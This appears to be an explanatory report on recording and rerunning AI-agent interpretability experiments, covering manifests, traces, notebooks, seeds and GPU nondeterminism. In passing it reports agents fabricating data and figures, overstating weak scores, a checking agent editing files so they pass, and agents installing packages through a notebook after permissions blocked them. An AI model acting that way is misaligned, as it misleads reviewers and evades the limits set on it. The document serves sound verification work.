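# Provenance and Re-execution of Interpretability Experiments Run by AI Agents

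## What these experiments are and what it means to run one again

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Researchers record the numbers the network computes along the way, change some of them, and see what happens to the output. Until recently people chose and ran these experiments themselves, but AI agents now do some of that work. An interpretability agent is a language model with tools that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on the internals of another model, called the subject model. It then reports a finding, which consists of a claim about how the subject model works and the numbers offered as evidence. The obvious way to check a finding is to run the experiment again. Whether anyone can do that depends on the finding's provenance, which is the record of the inputs, code and steps that produced it.

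### What the experiments measure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it runs on a laptop, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another's.

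Activations are hard to read directly, because a network packs in more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. Researchers get around this by training a second network, a dictionary, on a large stock of activations. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder. Leaving aside a constant, it approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

A penalty during training pushes nearly all the weights f to zero on any one token, so only a few directions are active at a time. Each direction is a feature, identified by its index in the dictionary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a public dictionary of 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Feature 17,491 has the automatic label "cryptographic keys", but on the paper's prompts it fired because the sentence contained the words "the keys".

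Reading activations shows only correlations, so researchers intervene to learn whether a component matters. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one from another input and see how the output changes. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the receiver's name is left off the end. After "Mary and John were at the shop, and John handed a book to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Suppose a researcher replaces one attention head's activation with the one it produces for a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model then stops preferring "Mary", that head was carrying information the task needs.

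The usual measure here is the logit difference. A model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and the logit difference is the score of the right name minus the score of the other name. Over 100,000 such prompts GPT-2 small averaged 3.56. Wang and colleagues then identified a circuit, a set of model components said to carry out a particular task together, made up of 26 heads. To test it they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10, and the share that survived was

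3.10 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 87%.

### From hand analysis to agents

People found those 26 heads by starting at the output and tracing backwards, one group of heads at a time. The search for components was automated first. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2023 method called ACDC used automatic interventions to prune a model's connections, while people still worked out what the remaining parts did.

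In the same year, Bills and colleagues had a language model explain neurons by reading text on which each neuron was active and writing a description in one pass. Such labels take little compute but are often poor. The forum post *Automating Interpretability with Agents* reports that 38% of one-pass explanations failed a manual check of the first 50 features from one dictionary. Some were too broad or too narrow, and some described the input when the feature was about the output.

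An agent, by contrast, picks its own next experiment. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and requests experiments to distinguish between them. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that testing competing explanations in this way produces better labels than a single pass. The gain is not reliable, though. Haklay's agent did about as well as a single pass over fixed results, and the agent in the forum post only matched the scores of the automatic labels.

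By August 2026 an automated system could run the whole cycle. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forms hypotheses about a model, runs the experiments, verifies the results and revises. In Pythia-1B, a small public model, it identified one attention head that the model needs in order to report what another person believes. Zeroing that head cut accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34 and barely changed the model's general ability to predict text.

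Khan and colleagues tested their agent on 84 small transformers built so that the role of every component is known. The stronger language models driving it usually began with a hypothesis that fitted their observations. The failures came later, in incomplete test plans, code that crashed and hypotheses left unresolved. When GPT-5.4 drove the agent, 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So an agent's tests need checking more than the rest of its work, though a write-up may describe them only briefly.

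### Why agents change the problem

Agents produce findings faster than people can check them. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan said the bottleneck for 2025 was reviewing and trusting agents, no longer getting them to run experiments. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reaches the same view in *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of its own practice, and calls the backlog "validation debt". *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks interpretability research. Human experts who did the same checks needed an average of 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, a reviewer would need nearly three working days to check ten projects from one night's run.

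The reviewer also can't save time by reading only the write-up, because even a careful reader could miss the kinds of problems Goodfire describes. Some agents generated synthetic data when a bug blocked the real result, and some presented a mediocre score as "meaningful signal".

But everything an agent does passes through software, which can keep a trace, the full log of the agent's prompts, tool calls, code and outputs. If someone saves the trace, it preserves even abandoned attempts, which human researchers rarely record. Goodfire has its agents work in notebooks partly for this reason.

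Interpretability experiments are also unusually well suited to rerunning. Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some compute, and because researchers can test many of the claims by intervening on the model. The same features make the work easier to check. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran 300 prompts through GPT-2 small on a MacBook in about ten minutes, and the statistics took less than thirty seconds more. A reviewer does need access to the subject model. GPT-2 small is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights for free.

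### An invented finding

The following example is invented. An interpretability agent studies GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect-object prompts of the Mary-and-John kind. It reports that a set of attention heads restores 87% of the logit difference, and that feature 4127 of a 16,384-feature dictionary at layer 7 tracks the repeated name ("John" in the sentence above). Whoever publishes the finding should ship a manifest with it, the file that lists everything a rerun needs, with exact versions and hashes. So far the invented manifest holds only the claims:

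```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE
subject_model: GPT-2 small
prompts: 1000 indirect-object sentences
claim_1: a set of attention heads restores 87% of the logit difference
claim_2: feature 4127 of 16384, layer 7, tracks the repeated name
```

Nobody could rerun anything from this, or tell whether the agent measured the 87% or recalled it, because Wang and colleagues published the same figure in 2022. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number without running an experiment. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognised the task.

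### Five kinds of rerun

A rerun is any repeat of an experiment. Five kinds matter for findings like the invented one, and they differ in how much of the original experiment they reuse.

The least demanding kind of re-execution is *recomputation*, which means recalculating the statistics from stored activations. An outside reviewer, meaning a person or system independent of whoever produced the finding, could load the values of all 16,384 features on the 1,000 invented prompts and check whether feature 4127 tracks the repeated name better than the rest. This catches arithmetic errors, a badly chosen statistic and a feature picked for convenience. Moghadasi and Ghaderi make such a check possible by releasing their full table of 300 prompts by 24,576 features, about 28 megabytes. Recomputation cannot detect errors made before the agent saved the file, such as reading layer 6 instead of layer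 7. It also cannot check the 87% figure unless the agent stored the outputs of its patched runs, because patching requires running the model.

In a *same-code rerun*, the reviewer runs the original code on the original checkpoint (a saved set of the model's weights). This exposes missing files, undeclared software, and reported numbers that the code never produced. Changing only the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, makes the rerun a stricter test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated their analysis, prompts included, with five seeds. GPT-2 small failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of the "keys" prompts every time, so the behaviour was real, but feature 17,491 was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five runs. A same-code rerun will not expose mistakes in the code, or a script that makes up its data, because it repeats them.

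A *dictionary rebuild* starts further back, with the reviewer training a new dictionary on the same model and repeating the analysis with it. Index 4127 will then refer to a different feature, which may have no clear meaning, so the reviewer checks whether any feature in the new dictionary tracks the repeated name. If none does, the finding may have described one training run of the dictionary more than it described GPT-2 small. A rebuild doesn't test the claim about attention heads, because that claim doesn't use a dictionary.

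*Reimplementation* means writing new code from the description alone. It exposes choices the description omits, which are common in interpretability. In one case found by Bai and colleagues, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but a second agent following the written instructions got 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, a detail missing from the instructions. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of indirect-object prompts, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi put its accuracy at 79.7%. They wrote their own prompts and counted a success only if the first word the model produced was the right name.

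The word "restores" in the invented finding leaves a choice of this sort unstated. The agent may have run the normal sentence and overwritten every head outside its set, or run the three-name sentence and pasted in the normal activations of the heads inside the set. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the second procedure, unlike the first, lets the signal travel along connections outside the circuit. They list six such choices, show that seven published studies each combined them differently, and find that scores for the indirect-object circuit, among others, shift a good deal with choices that look minor. Two programs written in good faith could therefore produce different figures for the 87%, which would show that the claim was underspecified.

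The last type of rerun is the *fresh-agent rerun*, in which another agent gets only the question. It tests whether the conclusion depends on the approach the first agent happened to take. Mechanist's developers ran a similar test, giving their system the claims of 16 published papers without the papers or their code. Human experts scored the resulting experiments between 83% and 92% on four aspects of reliability. These scores measure how well the system did the work, not the share of claims that held up. Goodfire counts several agents reaching the same conclusion as replication. It also reports that its own agent, told only to find interesting features in a genomics model, found one that researchers had already published.

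Whether a fresh agent's rerun agrees or disagrees with the original experiment, the result needs careful interpretation. Disagreement may come from a defensible choice. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) finds that independent agents with the same data and hypothesis frequently reach opposite conclusions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents analysed the same stock-market data, and those that measured trading volume in dollars found it growing by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrinking by 4.6%. Agents may also agree because they share habits. In the same study, every agent that ran on Claude Opus chose the same family of measures for market efficiency, and 87% of those on Claude Sonnet chose a different one.

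Memory is the other source of false agreement, and the invented example is extremely exposed to it. To test how much their agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results before the agent saw them. Performance held up under moderate scrambling but fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the results, so the agent was using the evidence at least in part. A reviewer would still learn more by asking the question about a model whose circuit nobody has published.

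### Reproducibility and replication

The usual words for all this are reproducibility and replication, and they are a mess. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as consistent results from studies that each gather their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, used the two words the other way round until 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them, so that "reproduced" now means obtained with the authors' own materials and "replicated" means obtained with materials developed independently. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, split the terms further, by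 which parts of a study change. Applied to the five reruns, the definitions come out roughly like this:

| Rerun | National Academies | ACM | Desai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | reproducibility | reproduced | dependent reproducibility |
| Same-code rerun | reproducibility | reproduced | dependent reproducibility |
| Dictionary rebuild | neither fits | neither fits | direct replicability |
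| Reimplementation | neither fits (new code, old data) | replicated | independent reproducibility |
| Fresh-agent rerun | replicability, if the agent makes its own prompts | replicated | conceptual replicability, if the design differs |

Reimplementation has three different labels in existing terminologies, so it is better to say what a rerun reused than to label it. Desai and colleagues add a point relevant to automated checking, that an outsider who runs the original code without examining whether it is correct has achieved only "external repeatability", which they think adds little trust.

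ACM and Desai and colleagues also ask for a different team, but it is hard to judge what counts as one when agents run the experiments. If the reviewer's agent runs on the same language model as the original agent, it has the same habits and has memorised the same papers, even though the people are different. For a fresh-agent rerun, a different team should therefore mean a different language model as well as different people.

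## Recording the run: code, environment and everything the agent tried

A fresh-agent rerun can start from the question alone, but every other kind needs something saved from the original run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some stage of research and found that 83% release code, but only 38% release the seeds or traces that would let someone repeat a run. It relied on public materials and did not test the code, so the share of systems whose results someone else could regenerate may be lower.

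### What to save while the agent works

Most developers keep code in Git, which stores snapshots of the files called commits. An agent may edit its code dozens of times in a session, so the last commit often doesn't contain the code that produced a given result. It is safer to commit before every run and store the commit's identifier with the result.

The code also depends on installed packages, which change from version to version. A lock file lists the exact version of each one. A container bundles the packages with the other software the code needs, including parts of the operating system. But Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, warns that a container image does not identify the training data, model weights, seed or hardware, or the choices a program makes while it runs.

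Agents can also change the environment during a run. Goodfire has seen agents try to install packages from the command line, get blocked by permissions, and then install them through a notebook. A package list saved at the start of such a session would be wrong by the end, so the list needs to be saved each time the agent computes a result.

A case from Bai and colleagues shows why the choices a program makes at run time should be logged. An agent looking for circuits related to uncertainty ended up studying GPT-2 Medium, and human reviewers criticised it for switching models without a reason. The reason was in the code, which fell back to GPT-2 Medium if the first model failed to load. Someone reading the code would still need a log of the run to confirm that this had happened.

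Each data file needs a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. For the invented finding, that file should hold the 1,000 sentences themselves, because a script that picks names at random may produce different sentences the next time it runs.

The record should also include the agent's instructions word for word. A request to "find the heads that copy the receiver's name" reveals part of the answer. Small changes in wording and layout can also matter. Ding and colleagues cite tests in which formatting alone changed a model's score by up to 76 points. If the agent writes a plan, someone should commit it before the first run so that a reviewer can distinguish what the agent intended from what it decided after seeing results.

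Finally, the record should include each tool call, with its inputs and whatever it returned. The harness (the software that runs the agent), rather than the agent itself, should write this log, because language models sometimes make up a plausible tool result without calling the tool. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. When Bai and colleagues first tested their checking agent, it sometimes changed the source files it was supposed to check so that they would pass. The researchers then restricted its file access and monitored the files with version control.

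### What unrecorded attempts cost

An agent working overnight can run an analysis many times, with different prompts, layers or statistics, and write up only the version that worked. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of looking significant when there is nothing to find, which is the usual threshold. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If an agent runs 20 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and reports only the best one, it will have a "significant" result nearly two-thirds of the time even when there is no real effect. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 20, to 0.0025, but readers can only do this if they know about all 20 tests.

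Scores that come without a p-value have the same problem. Suppose the invented agent's heads really restore 81% of the logit difference, and that changes in the prompts and procedure shift the measured figure with a standard deviation of 3 points. If those shifts follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 figures will on average sit 1.87 standard deviations above the true one:

81 + 1.87 × 3 ≈ 87%.

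The agent would have measured its 87% honestly, and most reruns would still come out lower.

A single run can also include a search that the reported result doesn't show. The hypothetical agent picked feature 4127 from 16,384 candidates. If none of them were related to repeated names, about 819 would still pass a test at the 5% significance level.

Crashes don't add to this problem, since a crashed run produces no result that could look good by chance. They still belong in the trace, because a crash often explains a later change of method, as the failed model load did in the GPT-2 Medium case.

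One agent's complete trace may still not record everything that was tried. Goodfire recommends running several agents on the same open question, reasoning that the effort is worthwhile if one of them finds something useful. This is a sensible way to explore, but it is also a best-of-n selection, and the successful agent's trace doesn't record the other agents' attempts. The count of attempts therefore has to include those of every agent that worked on the question.

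It is unclear how often agents drop unfavourable attempts. Goodfire has seen write-ups that emphasise the one input in 100 with a positive result, but does not say how often this happens. Ding and colleagues classify selecting results as a plausible risk rather than a failure they documented in their sample. In their coding, 67% of systems disclose how they chose which result to report. That figure is rough, because a second coder agreed with the first on this item for only 60% of a sample.

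### Trackers, graphs and versioned data

Nobody has to build this record from scratch. Ding and colleagues sort the existing tools into experiment trackers, provenance graphs and versioned data.

An experiment tracker such as MLflow saves each run's settings, scores, code commit and software environment, so someone else can repeat the run under the same configuration. But the tracker can't ensure that the write-up matches the run. Suppose the invented agent got 87% on its first 100 prompts and 79% on all 1,000, then reported 87% for the full set. The tracker would hold both figures, correctly labelled, but the error would go unnoticed until someone compared the write-up with the record.

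This gap can be large. Ding and colleagues describe a 2025 audit, EviBound, in which a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none passed verification. The gap closed once the system rejected claims without evidence from a run. A manifest can do something similar by listing the run and output file behind every number in the write-up. A short script can then check that the numbers match those in the files.

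A provenance graph records how the steps of a run connect. The usual standard is PROV, from the web standards body W3C. It describes things such as files, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or programs responsible. In the invented example, an activity called "compute activations" would use the prompts file and the model to produce a file that later steps use. RO-Crate, a related format, packages research files with a machine-readable description of how they connect. PROV-AGENT, a recent extension of PROV, adds an agent's prompts, responses and decisions to the graph.

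Ding and colleagues consider graphs the strongest of the three. By comparing graphs from two executions, a reviewer can find the step where they diverged, which is much more useful than learning that the final numbers differ. But a graph covers only the steps that its software observed, so it omits edits someone makes to a file by hand. The reasons an agent logs for a decision may also differ from what actually produced it.

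With versioned data, a reviewer can use the hash to confirm that they have the exact file named in the manifest, and the lineage to trace the files and steps that produced it. Neither shows that the agent registered the right file. If the agent saved activations from the wrong layer, a hash check would miss the error, and so would recomputation.

### Identifying each step by its inputs

Agents revise their work constantly, and after a revision it can be hard to tell which results are still valid. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a remedy that software build tools have long used. They call it execution lineage. Each step gets an identity computed from three ingredients:

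k = h(s, x, k₁, k₂, …)

Each step's identity is k = h(s, x, k₁, k₂, …), where s is the step's specification, x is a hash of its inputs, k₁, k₂ and so on are the identities of the steps it depends on, and h is a hash function. If any of these values changes, k changes, and so do the identities of all the steps that depend on it. Other steps keep their identities, so the system can reuse their stored results.

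Suppose the agent in the invented example computes activations from the prompts, picks a feature from those activations, runs the patching experiment separately and then writes the report. If it changes the statistic for picking the feature, it has to redo the feature selection and the report, but the activations and the patching result are still valid. If it changes the prompts file, it has to rerun everything.

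Rosen and Rosen tested this on a policy memo about telehealth. In one test they updated material on staff recruitment that was irrelevant to the memo, so the memo should have stayed the same. The system with execution lineage left it unchanged in all three runs. A language model working from the old memo and the current sources rewrote it in all three runs and added the irrelevant material in two. When the model was told exactly what had changed, it added the irrelevant material in all three.

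The samples are tiny, and only the lineage system received the map of which steps depend on which. The test therefore shows that such a map is useful, but not that an agent could produce a correct one. Reusing a stored result also differs from rerunning the step, because a matching identity returns the original answer even if the calculation was wrong.

### Notebooks and hidden state

Goodfire developed its own solution after its agents, when working with ordinary scripts, kept creating new files instead of editing existing ones. The files had names like `run_analysis_new.py` and `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`, and anyone who came back later had to guess which one had produced the result.

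Goodfire built Scribe, an agent that works in Jupyter notebooks. A notebook is a document made of cells, each holding a piece of code with its output beneath it. The agent loads a large model once and uses it in every later cell, so it doesn't have to spend several minutes reloading the model after a small mistake. Each notebook covers one experiment and has a timestamp and a descriptive name. Goodfire has released a basic version of the notebook tool, and Bai and colleagues built their checking agent on it.

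A notebook makes invented data easier to catch, because the code that made a figure sits just above it. Goodfire reports that one agent justified a made-up figure by writing "I'll produce a figure displaying the final log-linear trend that we'd expect". Someone still has to read the code, and Goodfire gives part of that work to critic agents, which review an experiment while it runs or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the saved session transcript.

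A well-known weakness of notebooks is that a result may depend on a value that no longer appears on the page, because the cells share one memory and the agent can run them in any order. Suppose the agent sets `layer = 6` in one cell, computes feature scores in the next, and then changes the first cell to `layer = 7` without rerunning the second. The saved notebook now shows layer 7 above scores from layer 6, and the code looks correct.

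The fix is to restart the notebook, run every cell from top to bottom, and publish only the numbers from that pass. Jupyter numbers cells in the order they ran, so a jumbled sequence is a warning sign. For long experiments, a clean pass may take a lot of time and compute. *OpenAI4S* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that deals with part of the problem. When its notebook session restarts and memory is lost, the system rebuilds what it can by replaying cells that its records mark as safe to repeat. If it cannot verify the result, it reports the recovery as incomplete.

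### Packing up a whole session

OpenAI4S also belongs to a recent group of systems that export an agent's entire session as one package. It keeps a ledger of actions that is append-only in normal use, a record of every cell with its code and output, and a hash for each saved file. It also lists the packages available to the process that ran each cell. If that list is missing, the record marks it as missing instead of substituting another process's list, which could look right but be wrong.

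The system works out which variables a cell depends on by reading the code, so it can include variables from branches that never ran. An optional feature links the files a cell reads to their saved versions, but it is off by default. Deleting a session can also delete its ledger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that environment records and full rerunnability are weak in every system they tested, including their own.

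*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) presents a similar package, a compressed `.science` archive containing a manifest, the conversation, the records of what ran, an RO-Crate description and the saved files. The format separates planned steps from executed ones and ties each review to the exact version of the file that the reviewer saw. If the sender leaves a file out, the manifest lists it as deliberately withheld.

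To test these rules, the developers staged a small session. The first output gave a mean of 8 instead of 7. A review caught the error, the agent corrected it, and the developers then added another revision that nobody reviewed. The plan also called for a statistical test that the agent never ran. After export and import, the records still showed which version had failed review, which had passed and which had not been reviewed, and they did not list the missing test as completed.

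The format may matter less than the habit of recording, since an ordinary folder with thorough documentation also held the evidence for all seven questions the developers asked about the session. In a separate example, they took a script and its input from a package and regenerated two tables that matched the originals byte for byte. That calculation used a fixed data file and no neural network, so it was about the easiest kind to reproduce. The package's table for linking outputs to inputs was also empty, so a reader had to work out those links from the code.

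### Plan, code and data, walkthrough and report

A complete session is a lot to read. Bai and colleagues propose a standard four-part package for interpretability findings that gives a reviewer a place to start.

- The *plan* states the goal, the hypothesis and the intended method. A reviewer compares it with the code to see whether the agent quietly swapped in an easier method, a check that 23.3% of the projects in their study failed.
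- The *code and data* let the reviewer run the experiment.
- The *walkthrough* explains how to use the code, and shows whether the agent has supplied enough information for someone else to repeat the work.
- The *report* gives the results and conclusions and links each claim to its evidence.

For work by agents, Bai and colleagues also expect the trace, including the prompts that people wrote.

Human researchers leave gaps in these packages too. One published project on removing concepts from language models reported testing its method against attacks, but its repository had no code for those tests. Another repository contained a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket.

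A good report can't replace the code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of 48 social science papers that other researchers had already reproduced. The agents had the data and a summary of the methods, but not the original code or results. The best agent got the direction of an effect right 91% of the time, and over 80% of its estimates fell within the original's 95% confidence interval.

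When the agents' results differed from the originals, the most common cause was that the paper left out a detail or did not match its own code. The agents' own mistakes were the second most common cause. For example, one paper did not explain how its data coded political parties. One agent assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly assumed 200. A language model assigned these causes by comparing the agents' code with the original code, so the exact share of each cause is uncertain, but examples like this one are easy to verify.

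Interpretability write-ups have the same kind of gap as regression tables. The word "restores" in the invented finding is an example. Kohler and colleagues conclude that the code should be the authority on what the researchers did, while the paper explains why.

### What journals and conferences ask for

Some economics journals already check before publication that submitted code and data produce the results in the paper. At the *Economic Journal*, data editors do this.

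Machine-learning conferences mostly rely on authors to report on their own work. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist on which authors state whether their paper comes with the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce its main results, and they may answer no. Applying for an ACM badge is also optional. Ding and colleagues find that reporting standards in the field have become more detailed, but following them is still voluntary and few people check whether authors did.

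For work by agents, researchers have not even settled what a standard should require. In an interview study that Ding and colleagues cite, people who had built systems on language models disagreed about how much of their prompts, settings and model versions they had to report. Ding and colleagues propose a checklist that requires the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them, and a full trace that includes the seed and the model. It rules out screenshots and selected excerpts. They would also like researchers to register hypotheses with a timestamp before the experiment starts.

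The invented finding could meet most of that list with a few more lines in its manifest:

```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE, continued
code_commit: 4e91c07
container: sha256:9b2f...
package_list: packages.lock, sha256:71ac..., saved at every run
prompts_file: prompts.jsonl, sha256:c05d..., 1000 sentences
agent_instructions: instructions.md, sha256:e8b3...
plan: plan.md, sha256:20fa..., committed before run 1
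trace: trace.jsonl, sha256:b6d1..., written by the harness
agents_on_this_question: 1
claim_1_attempts: 26 runs (6 crashed, 20 gave a figure)
claim_1_source: run 17, patching.json, highest of the 20
claim_2_attempts: 1 run, all 16384 features compared
claim_2_source: run 27, features.json, best match of the 16384
```

A reviewer can now see that the 87% was the best of 20 figures and should expect a rerun on new prompts to give a lower one. But the record still identifies the subject model only by name.

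## Fixing the model, the seeds and the arithmetic

Two people who both load "GPT-2 small" can end up running slightly different models. Their programs may fetch different files, split the text into different tokens or round the weights differently. If a reviewer then gets a logit difference that doesn't match the original, they can't easily tell whether the finding was wrong or the model was different.

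### Naming the subject model

Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open-weight models, keeps each model in a Git repository. The owner can change the files at any time, and a program that loads a model by name normally gets the newest version. A manifest should therefore give the revision (the identifier of one commit) and the weight file's name and hash. If the repository disappears, the reviewer can use the hash to check a copy of the weights from elsewhere.

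These entries show which model the agent requested, but it may have used another, as in the project whose code fell back to GPT-2 Medium. The human judge missed the reason for the switch, but the checking agent built by Bai and colleagues found it by reading and running the code. Bai and colleagues list load failures among the usual causes of failed runs, in projects by people as well as by agents.

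A switch like this can easily go unnoticed. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so every layer and head number in GPT-2 small also exists there. If the invented agent's code had fallen back to it, the patching experiment would have run without an error and reported heads from the wrong model. Only the dictionary would have crashed, because it takes activations of 768 numbers and GPT-2 Medium produces 1,024. The code should stop when a model fails to load, and it should log a hash of the weights in memory on every run.

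The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, needs its own entry. TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and replacing activations, adds a marker token to the start of each GPT-2 prompt by default. GPT-2's own tokenizer does not, so the same sentence can reach the model as two different token sequences.

Chat models also wrap the user's text in a template, and Llama 3.2's template inserts a date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that runs on either side of midnight therefore received different prompts. In one comparison, this made the outputs differ on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched, and it looked like a hardware problem. Storing the token IDs the model received is safer than relying on the text.

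The library can also change the model's weights as it loads them. TransformerLens, for example, can subtract averages that have no effect on the predictions. This shifts the activations, so a dictionary trained on one version of the model may decode activations from the other incorrectly.

The last two entries are precision and quantization. Precision is the number of bits used for each number. The 32-bit format keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one, while bfloat16, the usual format for large models, keeps seven. For example, bfloat16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). Storage and arithmetic can also use different formats. Some NVIDIA GPUs multiply 32-bit numbers in a faster mode that keeps only ten binary digits, and in Cooper and colleagues' tests this mode made errors around a hundred times larger.

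Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, often four or eight, so that the model fits into less memory. For a rerun, a quantized copy counts as a different subject model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, varied the conditions of a run one by one and found that quantization and precision changed the outputs most, ahead of the attention code and the type of GPU.

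### What seeds control

A seed can fix several random choices in an interpretability experiment. The program may draw the prompts at random. When it ablates a component, removing that component's contribution, it may also randomly draw the inputs that supply the replacement values or the heads used for comparison. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, starts from random weights and is trained on examples in random order. A model generating text at a temperature above zero samples each token according to its probability. Dictionary training also depends on a seed, and a new seed changes the features the dictionary learns.

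If the whole program uses one seed, all the random choices come from a single sequence, so if the agent adds a random step near the beginning, every later choice changes. Separate seeds for the prompts, the ablations and the probe prevent this. Even then, the same seed can give different numbers on a CPU and a GPU, or after a library update. The manifest should therefore point to the results of the draws, such as the lists of sentences or comparison heads, and include the seed only as a convenience.

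A server generating text usually processes several requests together as a batch, and the ordinary sampling function may give a request different random numbers when the other requests in the batch change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a fix in SGLang, a popular program for serving models. SGLang computes random noise from each request's own seed and adds it to the logits, so the same input and seed always give the same token.

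Seeds do not affect how the hardware rounds. Cooper and colleagues ran their tests with three different seeds at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and uses no random numbers, so the seed should have made no difference. Yet on one GPU, up to 25% of the pairs of runs whose settings differed only in the seed produced different text, because the server had grouped the requests into different batches.

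### Why the same input can give different numbers

Computers round after every addition, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets

100 + 0.4 = 100.4 → 100, then 100 + 0.4 = 100.4 → 100.

If it adds the small numbers first, it gets

0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, then 100 + 0.8 = 100.8 → 101.

The order of addition also affects results in the formats that models use. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The exact answer is 1.0043, but bfloat16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078, so adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078 and any other order gives 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the order doesn't change the answer for this sum, though it still does for others.

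A language model computes its activations from very long sums, which a GPU splits among many cores before adding up the subtotals. The order of addition can slightly change the result. When a model processes text, its kernels (the routines that carry out each operation on the GPU) normally add in a fixed order, but that order depends on the shape of the data, which depends on how many prompts are in the batch. On a busy server the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the same prompt gets slightly different numbers. People often blame these differences on cores finishing in a different order each time, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this is usually wrong.

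To measure the effect, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the kernels with versions whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

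Random timing does matter in a few places. Cankaya found it in one set of kernels for quantized models. The same weights gave repeatable outputs with one kernel and varying outputs with another. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) saw variation on an NVIDIA H100 with one prompt at a time, which stopped when they switched off one attention routine. Thinking Machines Lab also names a routine that can vary in the backward pass, the step that computes gradients. Interpretability researchers use gradients to train probes inside a model and to estimate many patching effects at once, so these methods need an extra check, the simplest being to run the experiment twice on the same machine and compare the hashes of the outputs.

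Different GPUs add in different orders because their circuits differ. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works out these orders by experiment. In one common operation, an A100 adds eight products and then eight more, while the newer H100 adds all sixteen at once. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of 10,000 equal products whose exact total is 1. An A100 returns 0.99999994 and an H100 returns 0.99999905.

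These tiny differences can add up to large ones in long outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 setups, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, always at temperature zero. One small reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups with bfloat16, and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. With only 30 problems, each is worth more than three points, and on a set of 500 the standard deviation was about one point. Still, the model's text changed on over 90% of the 500 problems with bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit.

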